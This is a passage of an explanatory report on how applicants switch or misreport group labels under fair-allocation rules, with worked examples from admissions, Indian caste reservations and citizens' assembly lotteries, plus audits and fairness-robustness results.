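# When people can choose their group: switching group labels in fair allocation

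## What group labels do in allocation, and how people change them

An allocation rule uses information about the people who want a scarce good, such as a university place, a school seat, a loan or a public contract, to decide who receives it. Many such rules use a group label, which is the group recorded for a person when the rule runs, such as a caste category, race, sex, income band or home district. Designers usually include the label to make the outcome fair between groups. But the label often comes from the applicant, and applicants who see that another label brings better treatment have a reason to change theirs. Changing one's label for that reason is called switching. A person's true group is the one the designer means the rule to treat them as part of, and their reported group is the one they declare. Fairness between groups concerns true groups, but the rule can usually use only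 reported groups.

### Why a rule would use labels at all

Leaving the group label out often fails to make an allocation fair, because other information reveals the label. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such clue reveals little, but a browsing history contains many, and a statistical model that would have used sex can infer it from them.

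Dropping a group label causes mistakes when the other data can't replace it. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained models to estimate diabetes risk from a US health survey covering 18,000 patients. They assumed that doctors should screen anyone whose risk exceeds 1.5%. A model without race or ethnicity underestimated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated that of White patients. It would give a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, so the patient would not be screened, although close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. By the 1.5% threshold, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss screening they should get, and about 9% of White patients would be screened unnecessarily.

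Nobody competes for a diabetes test in that example. When a good is scarce, the label is also used to decide how to share it. The same paper simulates a city that pays for rides to court. In the simulation, 5,000 White and 5,000 Black residents have court dates, the Black residents live farther away on average, and the budget is $10,000. Spending the money to get as many people as possible to court produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving them half of the rides produces 710, or 20 fewer. Statistics can't determine whether an even split is worth that loss, so the city has to decide.

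Almost any trait could serve as a group label, but most shouldn't. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the same textbook, uses left-handedness as an example. One employer who rejected left-handed people would be acting oddly, but handedness would become a special concern only if it limited people's opportunities throughout society. Rules single out race and gender because they have limited people's opportunities in this way.

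### A hundred places, two groups

This report uses one invented example throughout. An admissions office has 100 places and 1,000 applicants. Group A has 800 applicants, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Group B has 200, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 80. The gap could have any cause, including worse schooling for group B or a test that measures the group badly.

If the office ignores labels and admits the 100 applicants with the best scores, everyone above 87.5 gets in. All of them belong to group A, because nobody in group B scores above 80. If the office instead divides the places in proportion to the number of applicants, group A gets 80 and group B gets 20. The cutoff, which is the lowest score that gets a member of the group in, is then 90 for A and 72 for B, and each group has an acceptance rate of 10%. An applicant from group A with a score of 80 misses out but would get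 in under the label B, so the acceptance rates stay equal only as long as people keep their labels.

### Cutoffs, reserves and quotas

The most direct way to use a group label is to set a separate cutoff for each group. This works even when the number of places isn't fixed. In the diabetes example, doctors who wanted to screen the riskiest 85% of every group would set the cutoff at a risk of about 1% for White patients and about 2.5% for Asian patients.

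A reserve is a number of places for which members of a named group have priority. The admissions office could reserve 20 places for group B and open the other 80 to everybody. It would then have to decide whether a member of group B who earns an open place on score alone still uses up a reserved one. *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (Sönmez and Yenmez, 2021) explains that Indian law uses both rules. For historically oppressed castes and tribes, reserves in public jobs and publicly funded colleges are "over-and-above", so a candidate who wins an open position on merit does not use up a reserved one. For people with disabilities, and in several states for women, the reserve is a "minimum guarantee", and every position that a member of the group wins counts towards it. If ten members of group B had scored 95, an over-and-above reserve would give the group 30 places, ten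 open and 20 reserved, while a minimum guarantee would give it 20.

A quota sets a minimum or maximum number of selected people who must come from a group. Quotas are common where the selected people form a body that should resemble the public, such as a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people who deliberate on a policy question. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) quotes the ideal in John Adams's words: the assembly should be "in miniature an exact portrait of the people at large". A plain lottery would come close if everyone agreed to serve, but some groups volunteer far more readily than others. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, describe the usual remedy. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, ask those who accept to state their age, gender and other features, and then use an algorithm to draw a panel of fixed size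 that meets every quota. For each feature value v, such as "aged 18 to 40", the panel must satisfy

ℓ(v) ≤ number of panel members with v ≤ u(v),

where ℓ(v) and u(v) are the lower and upper quotas.

With the original scores, all three forms pick the same 100 people for the admissions office, provided that it fills any reserve or quota by score. The forms give different results when some members of group B score high enough for open places, or when a lottery replaces the ranking, as it does for assemblies.

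### Two ways to say that groups fare equally

A group fairness criterion requires some rate to be equal across groups. Write G for a person's true group and Ŷ = 1 for a decision to accept. Equal acceptance rates then means

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B),

that is, the chance of acceptance is the same in both groups. The division into 80 and 20 places meets this exactly. Designers often settle for less, for example that the lower rate be at least 80% of the higher one, a ratio that some writers connect with American discrimination law.

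This criterion is weak because it does not restrict which members of each group the rule accepts. *Classification* describes a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen recruits do worse, which gives their group an undeserved bad record.

Equal error rates compares people who are alike in what the rule tries to predict. Let Y = 1 if the prediction would come true for a person: the borrower would repay, the student would finish the course. The criterion has two parts:

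P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Error rates are equal when the office accepts the same share of each group among people who would succeed, and likewise among people who would fail. Suppose 160 applicants in group A and 50 in group B would finish the course, and the office accepts 80 of those in A, 20 of those in B, and no one else. It then accepts 50% of the would-be finishers in A but 40% of those in B, so the error rates differ even though it accepts the same share of all applicants from each group.

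Chohlas-Wood and colleagues object to both criteria. In their diabetes data, the single 1.5% cutoff misses 1.7% of White patients who have the disease and under 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. Doctors could make both figures 0.7% by screening White patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. But this would leave people in both groups worse off, because some White patients would have tests that do them more harm than good and some Asian patients would go without tests they need. Defenders of equal error rates reply that the criterion shows which group is harmed by mistakes, and that publishing the rates pushes decision-makers to collect better data. The objection is hardest to answer for a good like screening, where everyone who would benefit can have it. When 1,000 people apply for 100 places, any cutoff turns some of them away, so the dispute is over which applicants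 should get a place.

Both formulas use each person's true group. An office that audits itself from its own files uses the reported group instead, so it can find perfect equality where there is none.

### How a label changes

People over-claim when they declare a label to which they are not entitled. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) mentions false address claims in England that led schools to withdraw offers, and false income claims in Ahmedabad that led to the cancellation of admissions reserved for low-income families.

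People can also under-claim, which means not reporting a label they are entitled to. Applicants in India who don't state their caste category compete only for the open positions, and some choose to do so. Their reasons may not be strategic. *Designing Direct Matching Mechanism for India with Comprehensive Affirmative Action* (2020) cites a finding that, at a given level of wealth, people from subcastes with higher standing in their village are less likely to apply for reserved places in education. Some designers deliberately let people withhold labels. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) describes prediction models that let a patient report her sex but withhold her HIV status, or report nothing and receive predictions at least as good as those of a generic model built without group data.

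A person can also change the fact behind the label. A family moves into the favoured district, or a student transfers to a school whose pupils have priority. The new label is true, so checking it won't expose a lie, even though the rule may have prompted the move. In Vienna, according to Bansal and colleagues, temporary address registrations around school enrolment have raised concerns about fairness. Such a registration could be a false declaration or a very short move, depending on how the authority defines residence.

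Which of these ways to change a label are available depends largely on who assigns it. Often people assign their own, as when volunteers for a citizens' assembly report their own features. Baharav and Flanigan assume that these volunteers can freely misstate any feature and know exactly how the algorithm works. They chose this pessimistic assumption so that their guarantees wouldn't depend on a theory of how people behave.

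Requiring a document limits which group labels people can claim. For example, the US Work Opportunity Tax Credit pays employers about 40% of a new worker's wages, up to $6,000, if the worker has a certificate of membership in a targeted group, such as veterans or people with a felony conviction. *Screening Workers with Affirmative Action* (Huang, 2026) bases its model on this scheme and assumes that members can hide their status but non-members can't fake it. Real documents are less secure, as the income claims in Ahmedabad show, so an authority that relies on them still needs verification, meaning checks of a declared label against papers, appearance, ancestry or other evidence.

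An observer can also assign the label, sometimes against the person's wishes, which gives the observer a chance to manipulate it. Officially, applicants choose whether to declare their caste, but Sönmez and Yenmez note that officials can often infer it from a surname or a diploma. They document officials in parts of India who used such inferences to deny applicants positions they would have received by not declaring their caste.

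A new declaration may also be sincere. Suppose a woman with one grandparent from group B has always left the question blank, but ticks the box in the year the office introduces its reserve. She has switched because of the reserve, but her declaration may still be correct, depending on what membership of group B requires, which people dispute. A jump in declarations after a new rule is therefore not, by itself, a measure of fraud.

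### When honesty pays

A rule is incentive compatible if nobody does better by misreporting than by telling the truth. The procedure that India's Supreme Court laid down in 1995, and annulled in December 2020, did not meet this condition. Under it, a woman who declared a protected caste could not take an open position set aside for women unless her score already put her among the top candidates. Sönmez and Yenmez give an example with three positions and five applicants. One position is open to all, one is an open position with a minimum guarantee for women, and one is reserved for a disadvantaged caste. The applicants, from highest score to lowest, are two men from the general category (people outside the protected castes and tribes), a man from the disadvantaged caste, a woman from that caste, and a woman from the general category. The open positions went to the first man and the general-category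 woman, the caste position went to the man from that caste, and the woman from that caste got nothing. If she had not declared her caste, she would have won the women's position, because she scored higher than the other woman.

The definition depends on which misreports are possible. For labels that people can hide but not fake, Huang splits it into two conditions. Within a group, no worker should gain by choosing a contract meant for someone with different costs. Across groups, no member of the protected group should gain by hiding their status. No condition is needed to stop non-members from claiming that status, because they lack the certificate. Non-members may still prefer the protected group's contracts to their own. If they do, the rule fails a stricter property, envy-freeness across groups, which requires that nobody prefer another group's treatment. Patty and Penn (2023) establish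 conditions under which envy-freeness is equivalent to equal error rates.

A rule is either incentive compatible or not, but a designer may want to know how badly a rule fails. Manipulability is the most that a person or coalition can gain, or make others lose, by misreporting labels. For assemblies, Baharav and Flanigan distinguish three kinds of manipulation: raising one's own chance of selection, lowering someone else's, and taking seats from other groups. None of these measures covers a family that moves house and truthfully reports its new address, so a rule can be fully incentive compatible and still give people a reason to move.

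## Testing whether a rule rewards switching groups

Before anyone applies, a designer can test whether a rule gives people a reason to switch groups. This takes only the rule and a list of applicants, real or invented.

1. Take one applicant and list every label they could report, including the true one.
2. Run the whole rule once for each label, leaving everyone else's report unchanged, and note what the applicant gets each time: a place, or a chance of one.
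3. Subtract what they get by telling the truth from the best they could get. The difference is their gain, which is zero if honesty does at least as well as any lie.
4. Repeat for every applicant. Record the largest gain, how many people have one, and which label they would move to.

Step 2 requires a full run because a switch can change the cutoffs. The list in step 1 should include only labels the applicant could successfully report. If group B requires a certificate that outsiders can't obtain, an outsider's list should not include "B".

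Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, use the same kind of test to measure how far a rule is from incentive compatible. A rule is γ-incentive compatible if nobody can gain more than γ by misreporting, so γ = 0 means that nobody can gain at all. They study auctions, where a bid can be any number and a search through a finite list might miss the most profitable lie. Group labels come in finite lists, but the lists can be long. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly recruited in 2019 and 2020, selected members on seven features, including age, region and attitude to climate change. The categories in their published table give 8,640 combinations that a volunteer could report. An auditor short of computing time can test only lies about a single feature, of which there are 24 for each volunteer.

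### Both directions in the admissions office

When the admissions office gives 80 places to group A and 20 to group B, an applicant from A who scores between group B's cutoff of 72 and group A's cutoff of 90 can gain a whole place by reporting B. Group A has eight applicants for every point on the scale, and the cutoffs are 18 points apart, so this range contains 144 people, or 18% of the group. Two or three at the bottom of the range might still miss out, because an extra applicant in group B raises its cutoff by a fraction of a point. Nobody in B gains by reporting A, because the highest score in B is 80.

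That result depends on the scores. Suppose schools improve and the 200 members of B now have scores spread evenly from 20 to 100. The office still fills B's 20 places only with people who declare B, and the other 80 only with people who don't. B's cutoff rises to 92, two points above A's. Five members of B score between 90 and 92, and they can get in only by hiding their group. An auditor who checked only whether people gain by falsely claiming B would miss this incentive.

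With more complicated rules, comparing cutoffs isn't enough. The Indian procedure annulled in 2020 had no single cutoff for the woman who lost a position by declaring her caste, so we can see what she would gain by withholding it only by running the procedure both ways. The definition of incentive compatibility that Sönmez and Yenmez use covers only this kind of under-claiming. It requires that anyone who wins a position while withholding some of their reserve labels also win one when declaring them all. They credit it to Aygün and Bó's work on Brazilian college admissions, where under-claiming was the concern. A rule can meet that definition and still reward over-claiming, as the office's rule does with its original scores.

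### The climate panel

When a lottery picks the winners, lying about one's group changes one's chances. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Organisers want a panel of ten to discuss climate policy. In the population, 20% of people are less concerned about climate change and 80% are more concerned, so the organisers reserve two seats for the first group and eight for the second. They invite 1,000 households, and 100 people volunteer, four of whom are less concerned. The organisers ask each volunteer which group they belong to, then draw the panel, treating everyone who gave the same answer alike.

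A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats and has a chance of 8/96, or about 8%. By claiming to be less concerned, that volunteer joins four people competing for two seats and has a chance of 2/5, or 40%. A less concerned volunteer who lies lowers their chance from 50% to about 8%.

The numbers are small but plausible. Flanigan and colleagues based them on a real pool, which *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) lists as having 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. Real organisers also ask the question, though nobody can check the answers against a document. At Climate Assembly UK, 19 of the 110 people selected (17%) had said they were "not very" or "not at all" concerned about climate change, compared with about 14% of the population.

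The audit keeps everyone else honest. If several more concerned volunteers tell the same lie, the results change:

| Volunteers who falsely report "less concerned" | Chance for anyone reporting "less concerned" | Chance for anyone reporting "more concerned" | Seats the four truly less concerned can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.3% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 40% | 8.4% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 25% | 8.7% | 1.0 |
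| 16 | 10% | 10% | 0.4 |

The benefit of lying about one's group shrinks with each additional liar, and once there are sixteen, nobody else has a reason to join them. By then the less concerned group has lost most of its two seats.

### Three measures of manipulability

Flanigan and colleagues measure manipulability in three ways. Each measure takes the worst case over all coalitions of c people and all combinations of labels they could report. Here, π(i) is person i's chance of selection, "before" refers to the honest pool, and "after" refers to the pool that includes the coalition's false reports.

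- **Internal manipulability** is the most that any member of the coalition can gain: the largest value of π(i) after − π(i) before, for i inside the coalition.
- **External manipulability** is the most that the coalition can harm an outsider: the largest value of π(i) before − π(i) after, for i outside it.
- **Composition manipulability** is the most seats that the coalition can shift to one group, on average. For each group, add up π(i) after − π(i) before over everyone who truly belongs to it, and take the largest total.

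For a single liar in the climate panel, internal manipulability is 40% − 8.3%, or about 32 percentage points. External manipulability is 10 points, because the chance of a seat drops from 50% to 40% for each of the four less concerned volunteers. Composition manipulability is 0.4 seats, because the more concerned now expect 8.4 seats instead of 8. In the admissions office, each applicant is either admitted or rejected, so one lie can raise all three measures to a whole place. An applicant from A gets in, the last admitted member of B loses their place, and group A gains one place.

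In the climate panel, each liar gains less as more people tell the same lie, but the less concerned lose more. When four people lie, each gains about 17 points, roughly half of what a single liar gains, while each honest volunteer in the less concerned group loses 25 points and the group loses a full seat. A designer who checked only individual gains would underestimate the harm.

Coalitions can also do things that a lone liar can't. If one less concerned volunteer reports "more concerned" while a friend tells the opposite lie, the friend's chance rises to 2/4, or 50%. Such plots seem to be rare. Baharav and Flanigan relay anecdotes from people who run assemblies, who say that those who misreport mostly act alone, hoping to be chosen or to take seats from other groups. They tend to claim membership of marginalised groups that are hard to verify. It therefore makes sense to compute the gain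 to a single liar first, although the anecdotes can't include lies that nobody noticed.

### Why a skewed pool always leaves a reason to lie

The trouble in the climate panel comes from the pool, and a better algorithm can't remove it. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the population and a share q of the n volunteers, and the panel has k seats. Fair representation gives the group kp seats, and its nq volunteers have to share them. If the algorithm treats them alike, each has a chance of

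kp / nq = (k/n) × (p/q).

The average chance is k/n, and p/q measures how scarce a group is among volunteers. For the less concerned, p/q is 0.20/0.04 = 5, so their chance is five times the average. For the more concerned, p/q is 0.80/0.96, so their chance is about 0.83 times the average. Chances are equal only when p = q for every group, that is, when the pool already mirrors the population.

With two groups, lying improves a volunteer's chance as soon as the scarcer group is one volunteer short of its proportional number. If 19 of the 100 volunteers were less concerned instead of 20, someone from the other group who claimed to be less concerned would have a chance of 2/20, or 10%, against 8/81, or 9.9%, for telling the truth. A gain that small would hardly tempt anyone, so the size of the gain matters more than whether one exists.

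An organiser can avoid this result only by giving something up. A plain lottery gives each volunteer a 10% chance whatever they report, but the less concerned would then get 0.4 seats on average instead of two. Loosening the quota helps, but it doesn't remove the reward for lying. If the organisers guaranteed the less concerned one seat and gave nine to everyone else, lying would still raise a volunteer's chance from 9.4% to 20%. Organisers could verify age or address, but Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023) point out in *Mini-Public Selection* that they cannot check someone's beliefs. The remaining option is to make chances as equal as the quotas allow. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) counts a lottery as more equal when its highest chance is lower and its lowest chance is higher.

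Small groups limit that, too. If the quotas require one member of a group and only one such person volunteers, that person is certain of a seat under any algorithm. In four of the nine real pools that Baharav and Flanigan examined, the quotas guaranteed at least one volunteer a seat.

Recruiting more volunteers shrinks the gain from lying but doesn't remove it. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for the climate panel, 40 of them less concerned. Lying now raises a volunteer's chance from 0.8% to 4.9%, a gain of 4 percentage points instead of 32, but the liar is still almost six times as likely to be chosen. Flanigan and colleagues prove that this limit applies to all the algorithms they study, which meet the population shares on average. Their proof uses a group that is half of the population but an eighth of the pool, whose members have seven times the chance of other volunteers. In pools like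 this, of any size, all three measures stay above a fixed fraction of the average chance k/n (multiplied by c for composition manipulability). Some algorithms come close to that limit and others do far worse.

The dilution happens because the panel stays at ten seats while the pool grows. If an admissions office had ten times as many applicants and places, its cutoffs would stay at 90 and 72, and 1,440 people could each gain a whole place by switching.

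### What people have to know

The audit finds the best lie, but applicants may not know which lie that is. Flanigan and colleagues assume that volunteers know the population shares, the panel size, the algorithm and the true features of everyone in the pool. The first three are realistic, since census figures are public and organisers may publish the panel size and algorithm. They concede that the assumption about other volunteers' features is somewhat pessimistic, because volunteers report their features at the same time, but past pools show what kinds of people tend to volunteer.

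People can often gain by lying about their group while knowing much less. A more concerned volunteer gains by claiming to be less concerned whenever fewer than 20 of the 100 volunteers report being less concerned. They can guess this, because people who care little about a subject seldom volunteer to discuss it. An applicant from group A needs to know only that B's cutoff is lower than A's, not that it is 72. Reporting B can then win the applicant a place and can't lose them one, unless the office checks.

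Ignorance protects a rule better when people can't tell which label it favours. Suppose that, after the schools improve, a member of B who scores 91 thinks the cutoffs are equally likely to be 90 for A and 92 for B, or the reverse. Hiding her group wins her a place in one case and loses her one in the other, so her expected gain is zero even though her largest possible gain is a whole place. Balcan and colleagues estimate expected gains by averaging over samples of what the other participants might report. An admissions office could do the same by running the audit on each of several past years. Samples can miss a rare year in which lying brings a large gain, so Balcan and colleagues don't use them to estimate the worst case.

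With several features, a lie based on partial knowledge can backfire. Flanigan and colleagues tested three simple strategies on eight real pools:

- change the answer to one feature, choosing the most profitable lie;
- for every feature, report the value that is scarcest in the pool relative to the population;
- copy the combination of features that has the highest chance in the honest pool.

Reporting scarce values requires the least knowledge, because an applicant needs only a rough idea of who doesn't volunteer. In some pools it worked very well against Leximin, a widely used algorithm that raises the lowest chances as far as the quotas allow, and enlarging the pool didn't make it less effective. But in two of the eight pools, it lowered the chances of nearly everyone who might have tried it. Copying the most favoured combination became less effective as the pool grew, because the liar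 joined a group that was growing too. A designer should therefore run the audit twice, once with the best possible lie and once with the lie an ordinary applicant would think of.

An organiser who has only reported labels has to treat them as true, so the audit can miss an incentive that people have already acted on. In the climate panel with sixteen liars, 20 volunteers are recorded as less concerned and 80 as more concerned, the same proportions as in the population. Everyone has a 10% chance of selection and nobody could improve it by changing labels, so the largest gain in the audit is zero. To find the original incentive, the organiser needs an estimate of the true groups from another source, such as an anonymous survey of the volunteers or the pool from a panel that had no quota on that question.

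## What switching does to a fairness guarantee

Any one of 144 members of group A could gain admission by reporting B, but they can't all succeed because label B has only 20 places. Each switcher who gets in raises B's cutoff, which leaves fewer people with a reason to switch. How closely the admissions office keeps its promise of a 10% acceptance rate in both groups depends on where the cutoff settles.

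### When a tenth of them switch

Suppose that at every score a tenth of the A members who would gain report B, and that the office checks nothing. The tenth is only an illustration, since the real share depends on the stakes and on the risk of getting caught. Let t be B's new cutoff. Group B has 200 members across 80 points, or 2.5 per point, so 2.5(80 − t) of them score above t. Group A has eight members per point. Those above 90 get in under their own label, so only those between t and 90 gain from switching, and a tenth of them comes to 0.8 per point. Together these people fill the 20 places:

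2.5(80 − t) + 0.8(90 − t) = 20

This simplifies to 272 − 3.3t = 20, so t is about 76.4. True members of B now hold about 9 of the 20 places, and switchers hold the other 11. A's cutoff stays at 90, because all the switchers come from below it.

The acceptance rate of true B members has therefore fallen from 10% to 4.5%, while A's true rate has risen to 11.4%, a gap of nearly 7 percentage points. The office's files list 211 people under label B, of whom 20 got in (9.5%), and 789 under label A, of whom 80 got in (10.1%), so they show a gap of only 0.6 points.

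Even the 0.6 disappears if the office sets the split from this year's forms instead of fixing 80 and 20 in advance. Label B would then get about 21 places and label A about 79, so both reported rates would be 10%, but B's true rate would be 4.9%. The office would meet its criterion exactly for the reported groups, although a true member of A would be more than twice as likely to get in as a true member of B.

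### From a tenth to everyone

Let s be the share of gainers who switch, and go back to the fixed split of 80 and 20. The equation becomes

2.5(80 − t) + 8s(90 − t) = 20,

and its solution is

t = (2.5 × 72 + 8s × 90) / (2.5 + 8s).

The new cutoff is a weighted average of the two honest cutoffs, 72 and 90. The weights are the number of B members per point and the number of switchers per point. The formula holds until t reaches 80, the highest score in group B.

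| Share of gainers who switch | Cutoff for label B | Places held by true B members | True B rate | Reported B rate | Reported A rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 20 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 74.5 | 14 | 6.9% | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 76.4 | 9 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| 25% | 80 | 0 | 0% | 9.1% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 87.5 | 0 | 0% | 9.1% | 10.3% |

As soon as a quarter of the gainers switch, nobody from group B gets in. The reported B rate is still 89% of the reported A rate, so the office would pass the test that requires at least 80%.

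When s is above a quarter, only switchers compete for the places under label B, and the equation becomes 8s(90 − t) = 20. If everyone who would gain by switching does so, t is 87.5. The 20 people between 87.5 and 90 then get in under label B and the 80 above 90 under label A, the same 100 people the office would accept with one cutoff for everybody. This result doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, because when people can take either label freely, everyone in effect faces the lower of the two cutoffs, and only one such cutoff admits exactly 100 people. The climate panel's quota lottery likewise became a plain lottery once enough people lied.

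A designer with real data can use the general form

N_B × [1 − F_B(t)] + s × N_A × [F_A(c) − F_A(t)] = k,

where N_A and N_B are the group sizes, F_A(x) and F_B(x) are the shares of each group scoring below x, c is A's cutoff and k is the number of places for label B.

Some features of the example make the damage larger than it would often be. Group B is small, so even a modest share of A is large relative to it. If both groups had 500 members and 50 places, with the same ranges of scores, a tenth of gainers switching would cut B's true rate only to 8.3%. B's scores also stop at 80, so switching can leave the group with no places. If a few of its members scored in the nineties, it would keep some places at any level of switching.

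That the reported rates are nearly equal depends on a different assumption, that only people who will succeed switch. If all 144 members of A with scores between last year's cutoffs report B, the places go to the same people as in the last row of the table, but the reported rates are 5.8% for B and 12.2% for A, so an auditor would see a gap. The office would make things worse if it tried to close this gap by dividing its places in proportion to the new labels. Label B would get about 34 places, all of which would go to members of A, because 80 of the switchers outscore everyone in group B. Honest members of A with scores just above 90 would lose their places as a result.

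### How far a true rate can fall below a reported one

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) shows how far a classifier, meaning a rule that sorts people into accepted and rejected, can violate a fairness criterion for the true groups when it meets that criterion on faulty labels, like those in the office's files. The limit depends on the total variation distance between two groups, which is the largest difference in how likely any one event, such as "scores above 76", is in each group. If the distance between the true and the reported version of a group is at most γ, a criterion that holds for the reported group can fail for the true one by at most γ. The paper also proves that no smaller limit would hold in general.

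In the office, when a tenth of gainers switch, the distance between true and reported B is 4.9 percentage points. The gap between B's reported rate (9.48%) and its true rate (4.55%) is also 4.9 points, so the switchers do as much harm as the theorem permits. This happens because scoring above the cutoff, the event that best separates true from reported B, is also what wins a place.

An auditor can rarely measure the distance directly, so Wang and colleagues offer a substitute, the share of a group's true members whose recorded label is wrong. The distance can't exceed that share, provided the group is the same size in the records as in fact. One-way switching breaks this condition. In the example, no member of B misreports, so the substitute is zero, and an auditor who forgot the condition would conclude that the records were accurate, even though label B has grown from 200 people to 211.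 The auditor should instead use the share of people declaring B who don't belong to it, which is 11 in 211, or 5.2%. When people only move into a group, the distance can never exceed this share. The auditor should therefore sample and check the people who claim the favoured label.

A limit of 5 points means much less to an office that accepts a tenth of applicants than to a lender that accepts half. The later paper *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) makes this dependence on scarcity explicit. It cites strategic misreporting as one motive for its model, in which an adversary sees all the training data, picks any fraction η of the records and changes their group labels. Fairness is measured as the lowest group's rate divided by the highest. The paper's method learns a classifier whose accuracy is within 2η of the best fair classifier's and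 whose fairness falls short by an amount proportional to η/λ. Here λ is a lower bound, for every group, on the share of all people who belong to that group and are accepted by the best fair classifier.

If the smallest group is a fifth of the population and at least half of each group gets in, λ is at least 0.1. In the office, only 20 of 1,000 applicants are accepted members of B, so λ is 0.02. The guarantee requires η to be below half of λ, which would mean fewer than ten false labels per thousand, so eleven switchers are too many. The comparison is loose because Celis and colleagues study learning from records, while the office only ranks people. In both cases, though, the harm depends on the number of false labels relative to the small number of places the favoured group holds.

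Celis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a much better fairness guarantee without giving up accuracy, and that without some floor on λ no algorithm can guarantee anything useful, however small η is. Their upper and lower limits differ by a large constant, so the proofs show how the damage grows but not its exact size. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, let the adversary change everything in a record, including scores and outcomes, but only in randomly selected records. Some unfairness then remains whatever the learning method and however much data it has, and the amount is inversely proportional to the rarer group's share. They also show that the adversary can steer a method towards a classifier that is as accurate as possible but still very unfair, so an institution that monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice the problem.

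### Why switching does more harm than random error

Suppose that the 11 false B labels had instead come from clerical errors affecting members of A at random. Most of the 11 would have scores too low to be accepted under either label. About three would clear B's cutoff, which would rise only to 73.2, and true members of B would keep 17 places. Their acceptance rate would be 8.5%, compared with 4.5% when the 11 are switchers. The number of false labels is the same in both cases, but switchers are by definition people who gain a place from their new label, so each takes a place from somebody else.

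This matters for reading the experiments, many of which use random errors. Wang and colleagues used two datasets: 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, with a classifier that predicts high income, and 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, with one that predicts default. They randomly changed the group labels of between 10% and 50% of the people. A classifier that met the criterion on the faulty labels violated it on the true groups, and the violation grew as the errors increased. Two methods that are more cautious met the criterion on the true groups on average at every error level, but made more wrong predictions. One requires the criterion to hold for every version of the true groups within the distance limit. The other uses a small second dataset, containing both true and recorded labels, to estimate how often each true group appears under each recorded label.

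*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025), a follow-up, measures how well a model ranks people in each group. On the census data with a noise level of 0.5, its method had a fairness violation of 0.0316, compared with about 0.037 for two other fairness methods and 0.0766 for a model with no fairness constraint.

Methods that assume random errors in group labels can fail when somebody chooses the errors. Celis and colleagues built a dataset of 1,000 people in two equal groups, in which a nearly perfect classifier already had a fairness ratio of 0.8, the level they required. Their adversary took people from one group whom the best fair classifier would clearly reject and moved them to the other, which made the first group's acceptance rate look higher. With 5% of the labels changed, an earlier method designed for random errors kept the ratio near 0.8, but its accuracy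 dropped from 100% to 80%. The accuracy of their own method stayed above 99%. An institution that records the labels itself and wants good statistics has a reason to act like this adversary, but an applicant doesn't, since a hopeless candidate gains nothing from a new label.

Unlike random errors, switching also changes when a designer changes the rule. Suppose the office learns that people are switching and decides to admit 20 true members of B. It has to lower B's cutoff back to 72, which gives more people a reason to switch. If a tenth of those who would gain by switching do so, the office must give label B 36 places, 20 for true members and 16 for switchers. The true acceptance rates are equal again at 10%, but A's cutoff rises to 92. Honest members of A who score 91 are rejected, while members of A who switch can get in with 73. If a quarter of those who would gain switch, label B needs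 68 places, and if more than about 36% do, no number of places is enough.

If labelling errors are estimated before a rule is introduced, the estimate can mislead whoever designs the correction, because it leaves out people who switch groups in response to the rule. Missing labels cause a related problem. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), how an institution observes or loses labels changes both the disparities in its audit and the remedy it then chooses.

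### When people game their scores and keep their labels

Fairness can also fail when everyone reports their group truthfully, because people can inflate test scores, incomes or the number of children they support. Label switching in the office can at worst return group B to what it would get from a single cutoff. But gaming other information can leave a classifier designed to be fair with a larger gap between groups than one designed only to be accurate. *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2023) calls this fairness reversal.

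Suppose a lender faces the same 1,000 applicants, can make any number of loans and uses one cutoff for everybody. The most accurate cutoff is 85, which accepts 15% of group A and nobody in B, a gap of 15 points. To reduce the gap, the lender could raise the cutoff to 95, which accepts 5% of A and nobody in B, a gap of 5 points. Now suppose every applicant can freely add up to 15 points to their score. The cutoff of 85 then works like a cutoff of 70, accepting 30% of A and 12.5% of B, a gap of 17.5 points. The cutoff of 95 works like a cutoff of 80, accepting 20% of A and still nobody in B, a gap of 20 points. The cutoff chosen to reduce the gap now produces the larger one.

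The fair lender narrowed the gap by denying loans to 80 members of group A with scores between 85 and 95. They were the best placed to qualify again because they were closer to the new cutoff than anyone in group B.

Estornell and colleagues prove that this reversal happens at some level of gaming whenever the fair classifier is more selective, meaning that it accepts only some of the people the ordinary one accepts, and nobody else. The proof covers the equal-acceptance criterion and criteria that equalise either kind of error rate. If accuracy has one best cutoff and the gap between groups has one peak, the reversal happens only when the fair classifier is more selective. An office that always fills 100 places can't be more selective in this sense, so the result applies mainly to loans, benefits and other goods without a fixed supply.

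Their experiments used five standard datasets. For three of them they report what share of each group received the favourable prediction before any gaming:

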